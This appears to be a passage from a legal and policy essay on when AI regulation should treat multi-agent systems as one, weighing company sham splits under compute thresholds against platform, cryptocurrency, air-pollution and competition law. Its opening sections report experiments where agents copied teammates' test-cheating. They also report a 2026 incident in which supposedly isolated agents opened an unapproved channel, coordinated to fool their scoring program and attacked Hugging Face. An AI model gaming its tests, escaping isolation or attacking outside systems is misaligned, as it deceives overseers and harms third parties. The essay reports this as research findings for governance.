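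Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record cheated.

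Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after the first new cheats appeared, the share of agents cheating on the first problem had risen from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The agents' weights stayed fixed during these experiments, so the agents became more alike only because of what they read. A test of shared errors, run on each agent separately before deployment, would not have predicted this. Every agent in the networks was a copy of one model, which may have made the spread easier, but shared weights weren't essential. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when it saw no accepted cheat and in 86% when it saw one. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so copying also depends on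 the model.

The effect also faded when agents lost their context. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on their second problem.

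A behaviour can spread through a group of agents without the group acting as one. The cheating agents copied a way to pass their own tests, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a network had a goal. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems.

### Agents that organised themselves

A case from July 2026 comes closer to List's conditions. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. Some of them found an unapproved way to exchange messages and later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what they found (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

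About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR attributes it mainly to the agents' search for clues about the scoring program.

The agents developed roles that nobody had assigned. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also adopted terms for owning, pausing and vetoing the use of shared resources. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the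 others. Some efforts to coordinate broke down into conflict.

A description of the system's design would have recorded separate agents with no shared memory. The agents would have counted as independent under a separate-memory criterion on the first day but not on the second, although OpenAI had not redesigned anything. They would have failed a separate-weights criterion from the start, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model.

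In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) judges that the collective had "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its rules and projects outlasted individual agents, and agents that joined later treated them as reasons to act. But its membership kept changing, and it had no single procedure for making decisions. That seems a fair reading of METR's evidence, though part of the evidence also has a simpler explanation. Copies of one model with similar impossible tasks would have pursued much the same goal without any collective.

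The causal test could help decide between these explanations, but it needs interventions, and METR had only records. The closest thing to an intervention came early on July 12, when many agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but because so many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, the drop doesn't show how much the group had depended on its coordinators. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and warns that these analysts may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

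### Telling a good team from a disguised single system

In the voting simulation, the largest country had 412 citizens with different preferences. Under two of the three voting rules, the model could still treat the country as one agent. The citizens remained separate, but the voting rule turned their preferences into a consistent choice.

Good contracts could do the same for the independent build. If the company that runs A pays the other three companies according to how much their work improves the report, each of them has a reason to adjust when customers' wishes change. The four companies would keep their own models and could leave at any time, but together they might respond to an intervention much as one agent would. The copied build could look less unified if its instructions were poor. For example, copies of Claude in Anthropic's research system duplicated each other's searches until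 engineers rewrote their prompts.

Synergy has the same ambiguity. A high score shows that the parts complement each other, but not whether they belong to one network or to several organisations. Riedl and Rosas describe work that found synergy inside single language models, between components called attention heads, and they propose the same measure for teams of people and AI.

A rule that treated a high score as proof of a disguised single system would therefore penalise good teamwork. A company could also easily evade the rule by having its agents follow a randomly chosen leader for each task, as in the random-dictator rule. The product would then look less like one agent, but it would also be less reliable.

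A regulator would have to combine the behavioural tests with evidence about weights, training and control to find out why a group scores highly. If the models have no common ancestor and several companies run them, good contracts or a well-designed protocol more likely explain the score. If the agents share weights and one company writes all their prompts, the high score strengthens the case for treating them as a single system. The cause matters less for assessing risk, because a group that pursues one goal effectively can do harm whether or not its members are independent. A new prompt or a shared file can change the result, so any certificate based on it would need repeated testing.

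## How a company could split a system in name only

A company that wants its product to count as distributed only has to meet the law's criterion. It can write more sets of instructions if the criterion is the number of agents, or register subsidiaries if the criterion is ownership. The table groups these nominal splits by what the company divides.

| What the company splits | What it satisfies on paper | What still makes it one system |
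|---|---|---|
| Labels | A minimum number of agents, and often separate memory | The same weights and the same owner |
| Legal entities | Separate control, if only registered ownership matters | Contracts that let one company direct the others |
| Training budget | A compute limit for each model | One owner and one orchestrator |
| Weights | Separate weights, and sometimes separate ancestry | What the models learned from a common source |
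| Time | Any criterion, on the day of the inspection | Whatever the company joins together afterwards |

### Labels and legal entities

Splitting by label produces the copied build. It takes little work beyond writing the instructions, but it works only if the regulator relies on the company's own description, which the EU seems unwilling to do for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote them. A regulator could treat claims about architecture the same way. If a company sells "one assistant for your whole finance team" and mentions four agents only in its technical documentation, the four names are poor evidence that the system is actually split.

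According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft would also treat several AI systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as one when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. But the draft classifies systems by purpose, such as recruitment, and would not add up the training compute of the models inside them.

If a company put agents A to D into four subsidiaries, the system would fail a control criterion that covers affiliates. The company could instead sell three of the agents to unconnected firms but keep a contractual right to approve every update or to buy the agents back. Nobody would own all four, but the original company could still change or stop them, and a regulator would have to read the contracts to find that out.

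The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models already cover some of these arrangements. A company that has another firm develop a model, then sells it under its own name, is the model's provider. When a consortium has a model developed, the coordinator is usually the provider. Another rule looks easier to exploit. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the model's provider instead. A corporate group might try to use this rule to move the provider's duties from a rich developer to a small sister company that knows little about how the model was trained.

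How a company divides itself into legal entities can also affect who supervises its product. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission's AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices when an AI system and its underlying model come from the same provider. National authorities cover most other systems. A company might therefore change its supervisor without changing the product by moving the model and the system into separate companies, if the law treats those companies as different providers.

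### Splitting the training budget

Suppose a company has 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. One model trained with all of it would be well above the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If the company instead trains four models separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of them passes the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines don't combine the compute of separate models. The same approach works under California's SB 53 with every figure ten times larger.

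Splitting a system into four separately trained models may be a real split, because the models may differ a lot from each other. The split is a sham if the company presents the models as independent products when they only work together, under an orchestrator it controls.

A cheaper version starts from one base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which the company fine-tunes four times with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each:

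one specialist = 9 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^23 = 9.5 × 10^24

whole family = 9 × 10^24 + 4 × (5 × 10^23) = 1.1 × 10^25

The guidelines favour the family count, because the same provider does all the fine-tuning, although they don't rule out counting each branch separately. On the family count, the first two specialists bring the total to exactly the 10^25 threshold, and the third takes it over. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, so this provider should notify the Commission once it plans the third specialist.

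The measurements may be too rough to settle the matter anyway. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as about 1.24 × 10^25, so the permitted error is larger than the difference between the two counts.

If four unconnected companies did the fine-tuning instead, each would use about 5.6% of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold for outside modifiers. The base model would therefore stay at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and nobody would have to notify the Commission.

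### Splitting the weights, and other ways under a threshold

A company can comply with a ban on shared weights by briefly fine-tuning each copy of a model, and distillation can defeat a test of common ancestry as well. Distillation also reduces the compute that the company has to report. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines it as one of four loopholes.

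One of the others is heavy fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the cost of the original training, and Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a line between this and "disguised model retraining". They looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement in test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. In their calculation, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives

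extra compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

They round this up to 15% and propose that US law should ignore any fine-tuning below it. Their reasoning doesn't support such a precise threshold, because a detectable change in loss is not the same as a new capability. They cite a training method that greatly improved performance using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Parallel branches are also a problem for the proposal. In the family above, each specialist used 5.6% of the base model's compute, which is below the threshold, but the four together used 22%, which is above it.

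For distillation and related methods of reusing a trained model, they estimate that a developer needs up to ten times less compute to match the teacher. This is best read as an upper limit because it mixes comparisons of model size, training steps and compute. In the one comparison they plot by training compute, the best distilled models needed 60% less, or two and a half times less. The teacher could be an "incognito" model, above the threshold but never released. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the same route for a teacher that a company never markets or uses in the EU.

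Developers can also expand a trained model by adding new, untrained parts, which takes an estimated 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Or they can use more compute each time the model answers a request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. The extra compute per request is expensive for a product with many users, which limits the method's appeal.

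Adding agents is itself a way to use more compute per request, and none of that compute counts towards a training threshold.

The laws have changed considerably since Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, around the end of 2024. They discuss Executive Order 14110, a US federal order with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss California's SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. It would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was above the threshold. SB 53, which California later passed, counts fine-tuning whether or not the starting model was above the threshold.

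In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines answered several questions that the AI Act had left open.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Position under the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | No single estimate | The provider's own fine-tuning counts |
| Distillation | Up to 10 times | Private synthetic data counts, but the teacher's training does not |
| Expanding a trained model | 20% to 76% | The compute behind the reused weights counts |
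| More compute per request | About 100 times | Compute per request does not count |

The guidelines therefore made the distillation loophole explicit but did not close it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students. Four students trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each would be under the EU's present threshold but over a lowered one of 10^24. Covering students because of their teacher seems fairer, since it doesn't depend on a rough estimate of how much compute distillation saves, but the regulator has to know that the teacher exists.

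All four loopholes concern a single model that is more capable than expected from its compute, not several models working together. The four separately trained models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore stay under the threshold even if the EU adopted every remedy in the paper. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That helps when a harmless model exceeds the threshold, but a company that keeps each part below it avoids the scrutiny.

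### Separate at approval, joined afterwards

A company could show a regulator four models with separate weights, memories and training records, get them approved, and then join them. Under the EU's compute rules, the models' original training compute would be added together only if the company merged their weights, not if it gave them a shared notebook or started training them for a common reward.

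A lawmaker could attach a condition from the Commission's guidelines to the approval of a distributed system. When the Commission accepts that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the provider has to notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the information was misleading. It would be difficult to decide which changes are substantial, because an engineer can add a shared notebook in minutes.

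Agents can also become connected without anyone planning it, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. If a company in that position had told the regulator that its agents were separate, the statement would have been true at first but false within days.

### When a sham pays

Suppose a company has decided that it wants the legal benefits of a distributed system. A sham is cheaper than real separation if

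cost of the sham + p × fine < cost of real separation

where p is the probability that the regulator detects the sham, proves it and imposes the fine. Take invented figures of €2 million for the sham, €50 million for real separation and €300 million for the fine. The sham pays if 2 + 300p is less than 50, so p has to exceed 16% to deter it.

This assumes that the company's only alternative to a sham is real separation, but it could also accept the duties that apply to a single system. If those duties cost €20 million, the company would not spend €50 million on separation to avoid them, and a detection probability above 6% would make the sham more expensive than complying. The company would separate its system only if the rule offered a benefit worth more than €50 million, and the regulator would then need the full 16% detection probability, so larger rewards for distribution require better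 enforcement.

Mistakes by the regulator matter as well. If a company with a truly separate system has a probability q of receiving the same fine, the condition for deterrence becomes

p − q > 16%

A test that flags 30% of systems split in name only but also flags 20% of truly distributed systems would not be enough. Several available tests have this problem with false positives, because unrelated models share many errors and good teams can behave like single agents.

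The EU's existing penalties give some idea of a realistic fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but less than €48 million for a company with a turnover below €1.6 billion. In the example, the sham would be profitable for the smaller company even if detection were certain, so a regulator would need another sanction for such companies. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

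There are no good estimates of p. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers. That channel may matter more than the number of inspectors, because the engineers who maintain a sham split would know that the four agents are one model.

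### Honest reasons for the same design

Most companies that divide a system do it for cost, speed or security, not to evade a law. Derived models are also common. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama on the public site Hugging Face. A regulator that treated every family of related models as suspicious would spend nearly all its time investigating ordinary engineering.

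A decomposition is a sham when the company's claim that its parts are independent is untrue. Motive is probably the wrong test. A company that uses the copied build for speed and describes it accurately has evaded nothing, and commissioning four unrelated models complies with the rule even if the reasons are purely legal. A regulator could still find some evidence of motive by asking whether the company used the same design before the rule existed, whether it uses it in countries without the rule, and whether its engineers' reasons match what its lawyers wrote.

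### Performance and safety

If a sham split made products much worse, the market would discourage it without a regulator's help. But a model performs about as well under four names as under one, and transferring it to another legal entity doesn't change its output at all.

Splitting a training budget across several models does make each model weaker. Under the scaling relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a model trained with all 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would have a test loss about 19% lower than each of four models trained with a quarter of it. That difference is large, since even a 2% difference is detectable, although loss is only a rough guide to usefulness. Training the four models would cost about the same in total as training the single one.

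An orchestrator might recover some of what the smaller models lack. Harned reports that researchers combined six openly available models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of which answers people would prefer, at a lower running cost. Harned notes that each of the six was below 10^26 FLOP, but GPT-4o probably was too, since Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above that level at the end of 2024. The result therefore does not show that models below a threshold can match one above it.

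A rule might also push companies into designs that are really separate but less safe. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the compute threshold encourages providers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". For example, a company could build a team of four models, each just below 10^25 FLOP. It would avoid the duty to evaluate each model for systemic risk, and nobody would have to evaluate the team.

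Criteria for distribution could have worse effects than a sham split. If a system counts as distributed only when no organisation can shut down all its agents, a company has to give up its off switch to qualify. A ban on reading other agents' records would rule out a monitoring agent that sees everything the others do, unless the law exempted it. If the agents must make different mistakes, a company could comply by replacing a good model with a worse one. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies would respond in these ways, but each response follows fairly directly from its criterion. These effects would be harder to deal with than a sham, because the company would be complying with the law.

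## How other laws deal with artificial splitting and claims of decentralisation

Companies have long split services, factories and firms to stay under legal thresholds, so other fields of law already have rules for deciding when to count the parts as one. The EU's rules for online platforms ban this kind of splitting. US air-pollution permitting and competition law count factories or companies together if they share a controller. Cryptocurrency law has had to define decentralisation.

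### Splitting an online platform

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the undertakings that provide the largest core platform services, such as search engines and app stores. An undertaking includes every company in a group linked by direct or indirect control, so a company cannot avoid these duties by moving a service into a subsidiary.

The Act presumes that an undertaking is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and one of its services has enough users. The undertaking needs a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and must offer the service in at least three EU countries. The service needs at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, also for three years.

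Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service to get round these thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. If the European Commission suspects a split, it can demand any information it considers necessary. It can still designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split.

Much of the burden of proof falls on the company. It has to notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds, and to contest the presumption it has to supply arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. If the company withholds information, the Commission can decide from what it already has. But someone still has to decide what counts as one service before counting its users.

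That question went to court because Apple said it ran five separate app stores, for iPhones, iPads, watches, Macs and televisions. Only the iPhone store met the thresholds on its own, so on Apple's count the duties would not have applied to the other four. In July 2026, the General Court of the European Union upheld the Commission's decision to treat all five as one service (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026).

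Under an annex to the Act, services of the same kind are distinct if their end users or business users use them for different purposes. Apple's evidence covered how often people used each of its five stores, what kinds of apps they downloaded, the size of each catalogue and how each store appeared on screen. The court found that none of this changed the stores' common purpose of bringing app developers and customers together. The Commission had also noted that Apple applied much the same rules to all five stores and sometimes presented them as one service.

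The court used Article 13 only as support. It held that the Commission may consider any relevant fact showing that several services are really one, especially when the Commission doesn't accept the company's own description. The court did not find that Apple had intended to evade the law, and its ruling did not require such a finding. Apple could appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

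The court also accepted that Apple's operating systems could be separate services even though its app stores were not. The Act defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls, and an app store by the transactions it makes possible. The number of services therefore depended on how the Act defines each type, much as the number of models in the fine-tuned build depends on the definition of a model.

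The court reads the Act's definitions as "technology neutral" so that a gatekeeper's technical choices don't affect how its service is classified. An architecture-based rule would make classification depend on those choices. The same-purpose test is also hard to apply to agents. Apple's stores did the same job on different devices, whereas agents B, C and D do different jobs for one report. Customers who only buy reports have a single purpose. But if the company also sold C separately to people who just want figures extracted, it could argue that C was a distinct service, and a few cheap subscriptions might be enough to support the argument.

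Companies can still get below a threshold by actually changing a service. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes how Meta removed business users from Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and took it off the list in April 2025. The Commission can also investigate services that don't meet the thresholds, as it began doing with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025.

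The EU's AI Act appears to have no equivalent of the ban on splitting. If it had one, the Commission could demand the training records of a company that had divided its compute among four models, each just under the threshold, and add up the four totals. The combined figure would be less informative than a platform's total number of users. It would be a good reason to test the four models working together, but a poor measure of what they can do together.

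### Defining decentralisation in cryptocurrency law

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and people can trade digital tokens on it. US securities law generally requires companies that raise money from investors to publish information about their business. Some token projects argue that this requirement makes no sense for them because no company is in charge. Congress has tried to specify when a project has no company in charge.

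The resulting bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act, is not law, so its definitions are drafts that no court has applied. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025, but it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed in a Senate procedural vote on September 15, 2026, as MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) reports. Senator-elect Andy Barr wants financial regulators to use the text as a blueprint for their own rules. Two House Democrats see a way to revive the bill in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026).

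The House bill relied on the idea of a "mature blockchain system", meaning one "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control", as quoted in Law360's *Congress Crypto Movement Could Bring CFTC Clarity At Last*. Tokens on a system certified as mature could be exempt from some disclosure duties. A summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC puts the threshold for too much control by a single entity at 20%.

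A fixed limit like this is easy to check, but a small group can hold control while each member stays below it. If five people hold 19% of the votes each, any three of them have a majority, yet none reaches 20%. Whether the law treats them as one person then depends on how it defines acting together, and the drafts changed on this point. The Senate Banking Committee's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a May 2026 draft, treated participants in a shared system of governance as separate persons unless they were under common control or had an agreement to act in concert. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had used similar wording. The July 2026 version, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, refers instead to any "agreement, arrangement, or understanding to jointly exercise control". Under this wording, an informal understanding would be enough for the law to treat them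 as one, but it would have to concern control.

The July version would also presume that a token's value depends on somebody's managerial or entrepreneurial efforts, according to the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026). The originator, or a firm that deals in the token, could rebut that presumption with a written certification supported by reasonable evidence. An AI law could similarly presume that the agents in one product form a single system until the company provides evidence that they don't.

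The Senate bill has a separate test for trading protocols, programs that let people trade directly with each other under automatic rules while keeping custody of their own assets. Croke Fairchild's *The (Non)Decentralized Trading Protocol* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier Senate version, explains that a protocol fails to count as decentralised if any of these is true:

- One person or coordinated group can control it or materially change how it works, through any contract, arrangement, understanding or other means.
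- It does not run solely on transparent rules that its developers wrote into the code in advance.
- One person or coordinated group can use the protocol itself to restrict or block users.

The condition on control would work well for AI. It covers the copied build, whose owner can replace the base model, and would also cover a company that sold its agents to other firms but kept a right to approve their updates. The condition on rules would be useless, because no language model runs solely on rules written in advance.

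The condition on blocking users could make products less safe. Croke Fairchild explains that a protocol could lose its decentralised status if it automatically rejected addresses on a sanctions list and one group controlled the list. The same check on a website that leads to the protocol would not affect that status, so the firm advises clients to put it there. An AI company under a similar rule would have a reason to remove misuse filters from its agents and keep them only on its website, where people could avoid them by reaching the agents another way.

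The bill makes an exception for emergencies. A security council can intervene during a specific, documented cyberattack without making the protocol centralised, as long as its powers are temporary, the project has disclosed them in advance and no one can use them alone. The council can't use them for unrelated upgrades. An AI law could allow emergency shutdowns on similar terms, so that a system could have an off switch and still qualify as distributed.

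Under another exception, which would be dangerous to copy, running infrastructure does not by itself count against a protocol. Croke Fairchild notes that this protects even a central sequencer, the program that puts a network's transactions in order. An orchestrator does something similar when it passes messages between agents. If an AI law exempted "infrastructure", the company running agent A could call A a message router, even though A also assigns the work and decides which results to use.

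The bill's most useful provision for AI may be the one that would require financial regulators to base duties on what the people in control actually do, such as trading or holding assets for others. Regulators would have to do this "without regard to technological form, distributed architecture, or purportedly decentralized characterization". A false claim of decentralisation would then have much less legal value.

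There is good reason to distrust claims of decentralisation. Gencer and colleagues measured the two largest blockchains in 2018 and found that four miners had more than 53% of Bitcoin's computing power, while three had 61% of Ethereum's. Miners supplied the computing power that added new transactions to the record, but many were pools that combined equipment from numerous owners, so the figures overstate how much each pool's operator controlled. The analysis company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in ten large projects run by token holders' votes, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. This shows that the number of participants is a poor guide to who is in control, although it doesn't prove that the largest holders voted together.

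In one US case, the company bZeroX, which ran a trading protocol, handed control of it in 2021 to an organisation of token holders later called Ooki DAO. A founder was open about the motive, telling members that the transfer would leave the project unable to comply when regulators asked it to. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the organisation anyway, and in 2023 a federal court ordered it to pay $643,542 and stop operating. The organisation never appeared in court, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

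The EU took a much simpler approach. Its 2023 regulation on crypto-assets does not cover services provided in a "fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", according to a recital (an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose). Partly decentralised services remain covered. The regulation doesn't define "fully", set a threshold or specify who has to prove what, so national authorities have to decide whether each service is exempt. An AI law that exempted "distributed" systems without further detail would leave regulators in the same position.

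### Adding up sources of air pollution

The same problem arises in US air-pollution law. A plant that can emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs an operating permit as a "major source". An owner with three furnaces that can each emit 40 tons would like the regulator to consider each furnace separately, because together they can emit 120 tons.

The unit is the stationary source. Under federal rules, polluting activities belong to one source if they meet all three of these conditions:

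- They are in the same industrial group, which usually means that their industry codes start with the same two digits.
- They stand on contiguous or adjacent properties.
- The same person, or persons under common control, control them.

The operator must describe its emissions in the permit application and certify the information. A state authority normally decides how many sources there are, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can object.

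A dispute over a gas-processing plant in Michigan showed the limits of this test. Summit Petroleum owned the plant and about 100 gas wells spread over 43 square miles. The plant alone emitted just under 100 tons a year. The EPA counted the plant and the wells as one source because they worked together, although some of the wells were miles away. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected this and held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, not to how closely two facilities depend on each other.

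When the EPA wrote the definition in 1980, it considered a test of functional connection but rejected it as subjective and likely to require detailed analysis of every site. Three decades later it tried to get the same result by interpreting the word "adjacent", but lost in court. In AI systems, the distance between parts is irrelevant and their dependence on each other often matters most. If legislators want regulators to consider whether agents can work without each other, they should write that into the law, despite the extra work involved, rather than rely on regulators to interpret it that way.

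The EPA considers function to some extent when it deals with support facilities. If one facility mainly helps to make another's product, for example by storing or transporting it, the EPA can put both in the same industrial group even when their codes differ. By analogy, agents B, C and D would all support A's report, so the company couldn't separate them by classifying one as a search service and another as a programming tool.

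Common control can also be hard to judge. In 2018 the EPA considered whether a landfill in Pennsylvania and a separately owned plant that would process its gas were under common control. The plant depended on the landfill, but the EPA advised that dependence did not amount to control. Control meant the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules, and neither company had that power over the other. An AI law could define control just as specifically, as the power to decide on an agent's weights, instructions or shutdown. That would help classify the independent build, where A's company chooses which results to use but can't change anyone else's model.

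Two other features of air-pollution law would be worth copying. First, the thresholds depend on what a plant could emit at full capacity, and a restriction such as shorter operating hours lowers that figure only if it is enforceable. A regulator could likewise assess agents by what they could do with every tool the company is free to give them, unless the company had accepted a binding restriction. Second, under the rules for especially hazardous pollutants, dividing the ownership of an operation has no effect if control doesn't really change. A similar rule would cover a company that registers its four agents under four names.

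### Parents and subsidiaries in competition law

Competition law has to decide who counts as one actor because it bans agreements between competitors, and a company can't make an agreement with itself. In the United States, a plaintiff suing under the main ban has to prove that separate actors agreed. In the leading case, *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a jury had found that the steel company Copperweld and its wholly owned subsidiary, Regal Tube, conspired to keep a new rival out of the market for steel tubing.

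The Supreme Court overturned the verdict, holding that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary always have the same interests. It compared them to a team of horses with one driver. It didn't matter how much freedom the parent usually gave the subsidiary, because the parent could take full control whenever it wanted. The same reasoning applies to the copied build, because its owner can rewrite all four agents' instructions in an afternoon, even if it has let them work for months without interfering.

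Companies in these cases usually want to count as a single entity, whereas an AI company under a law that favours distribution wants to count as several. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), 32 separately owned football teams had licensed their logos through one joint company, which gave a single manufacturer the exclusive right to make caps. The teams argued that they were a single entity for this purpose, but the Supreme Court disagreed because they remained "independent centers of decisionmaking" that could have competed for such deals. The Court looked at how the arrangement worked in practice rather than its legal form, as it had when it treated Copperweld and Regal as one entity despite their separate incorporation.

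EU competition law uses the single economic unit, or undertaking, partly to decide who pays a fine. The European Commission fined Akzo Nobel for its subsidiaries' part in a cartel for choline chloride, an animal-feed additive. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to prove that Akzo Nobel owned all the subsidiaries' shares. Akzo Nobel then had to prove that the subsidiaries decided their own conduct on the market, and it failed to do so. In a 2021 case involving Goldman Sachs, the court applied the same presumption to a parent that had sold some of its shares in a subsidiary but still held all the voting rights.

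A presumption of this kind would suit an AI regulator, which can check company registers and contracts much more easily than it can find out who really gives the orders. It would also help if either classification, as one system or as several, brought both benefits and burdens. In EU competition law, a group that counts as one undertaking can make internal agreements without forming a cartel, but a fine for one subsidiary can reach 10% of the whole group's turnover. AI rules could similarly require a company that wanted its four agents to count as four systems to evaluate, document and insure each one separately. That would make a nominal split more expensive, though it would also burden companies whose agents really are separate.

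### Intent, power and effect

These laws rely on evidence of why a company divided something, who has power over the parts, and what the parts do together.

| Law | Intent | Power | Effect or function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Part of the ban on splitting, but not needed to count services | Defines the undertaking | Users' purposes decide what counts as one service |
| Senate cryptocurrency bill | Not needed | A power to alter or block is enough | The controllers' activities determine their duties |
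| Air-pollution permits | Not needed to combine sources | Required | Considered mainly through support facilities |
| US competition law | Not needed | Decisive for a wholly owned subsidiary | Decisive for joint ventures |
| EU competition law | Not needed | Full ownership creates a presumption | The parent can rebut it with evidence of independent conduct |

Intent matters least, even where the law mentions it. That seems right for AI too, since most splits have legitimate engineering reasons and few founders state their plans to avoid regulators as openly as bZeroX's did. A regulator could decide how many systems there are without considering motive, then consider intent when setting the fine.

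Tests of power take less work than tests of effect because the evidence is mostly in contracts, company registers and access permissions. But they don't show how the parts behave, and a control criterion for AI has the same weakness.

Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, argue for testing effects. They discuss a different part of Article 13, which bars gatekeepers from evading their duties after designation, but their method could also apply to splitting. The regulator works out what result a rule is meant to produce or prevent, analyses the effects of the suspicious practice, and compares the two. If the practice leads to an equivalent outcome, it counts as circumvention.

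A compute threshold is meant to prevent highly capable systems from reaching customers without a safety evaluation. The regulator would test the split product as a whole and compare it with single models above the threshold. If it performed at their level, the company would have to give it the same safety evaluation. This would apply to four models that are each below the threshold but together match a single model above it, whatever the company intended.

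Franck and Peitz acknowledge that equivalence is ultimately a value judgment, and that their approach reaches its limits when a company redesigns its whole business. An AI regulator would have similar trouble with a company that replaced one large model with a group of small ones. The group might match the large model at programming but be much worse at biology, so the law would have to specify which abilities matter.

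### Different owners and a common ancestor

None of these laws would group together four unconnected companies whose agents run on the same open-weight model and share its errors. The companies would be four undertakings under the Digital Markets Act. Under the Senate bill they would be separate persons, because running the same model is not an agreement to exercise control. They would not be under common control for the purposes of air-pollution law, and they would be four independent decision-makers under competition law.

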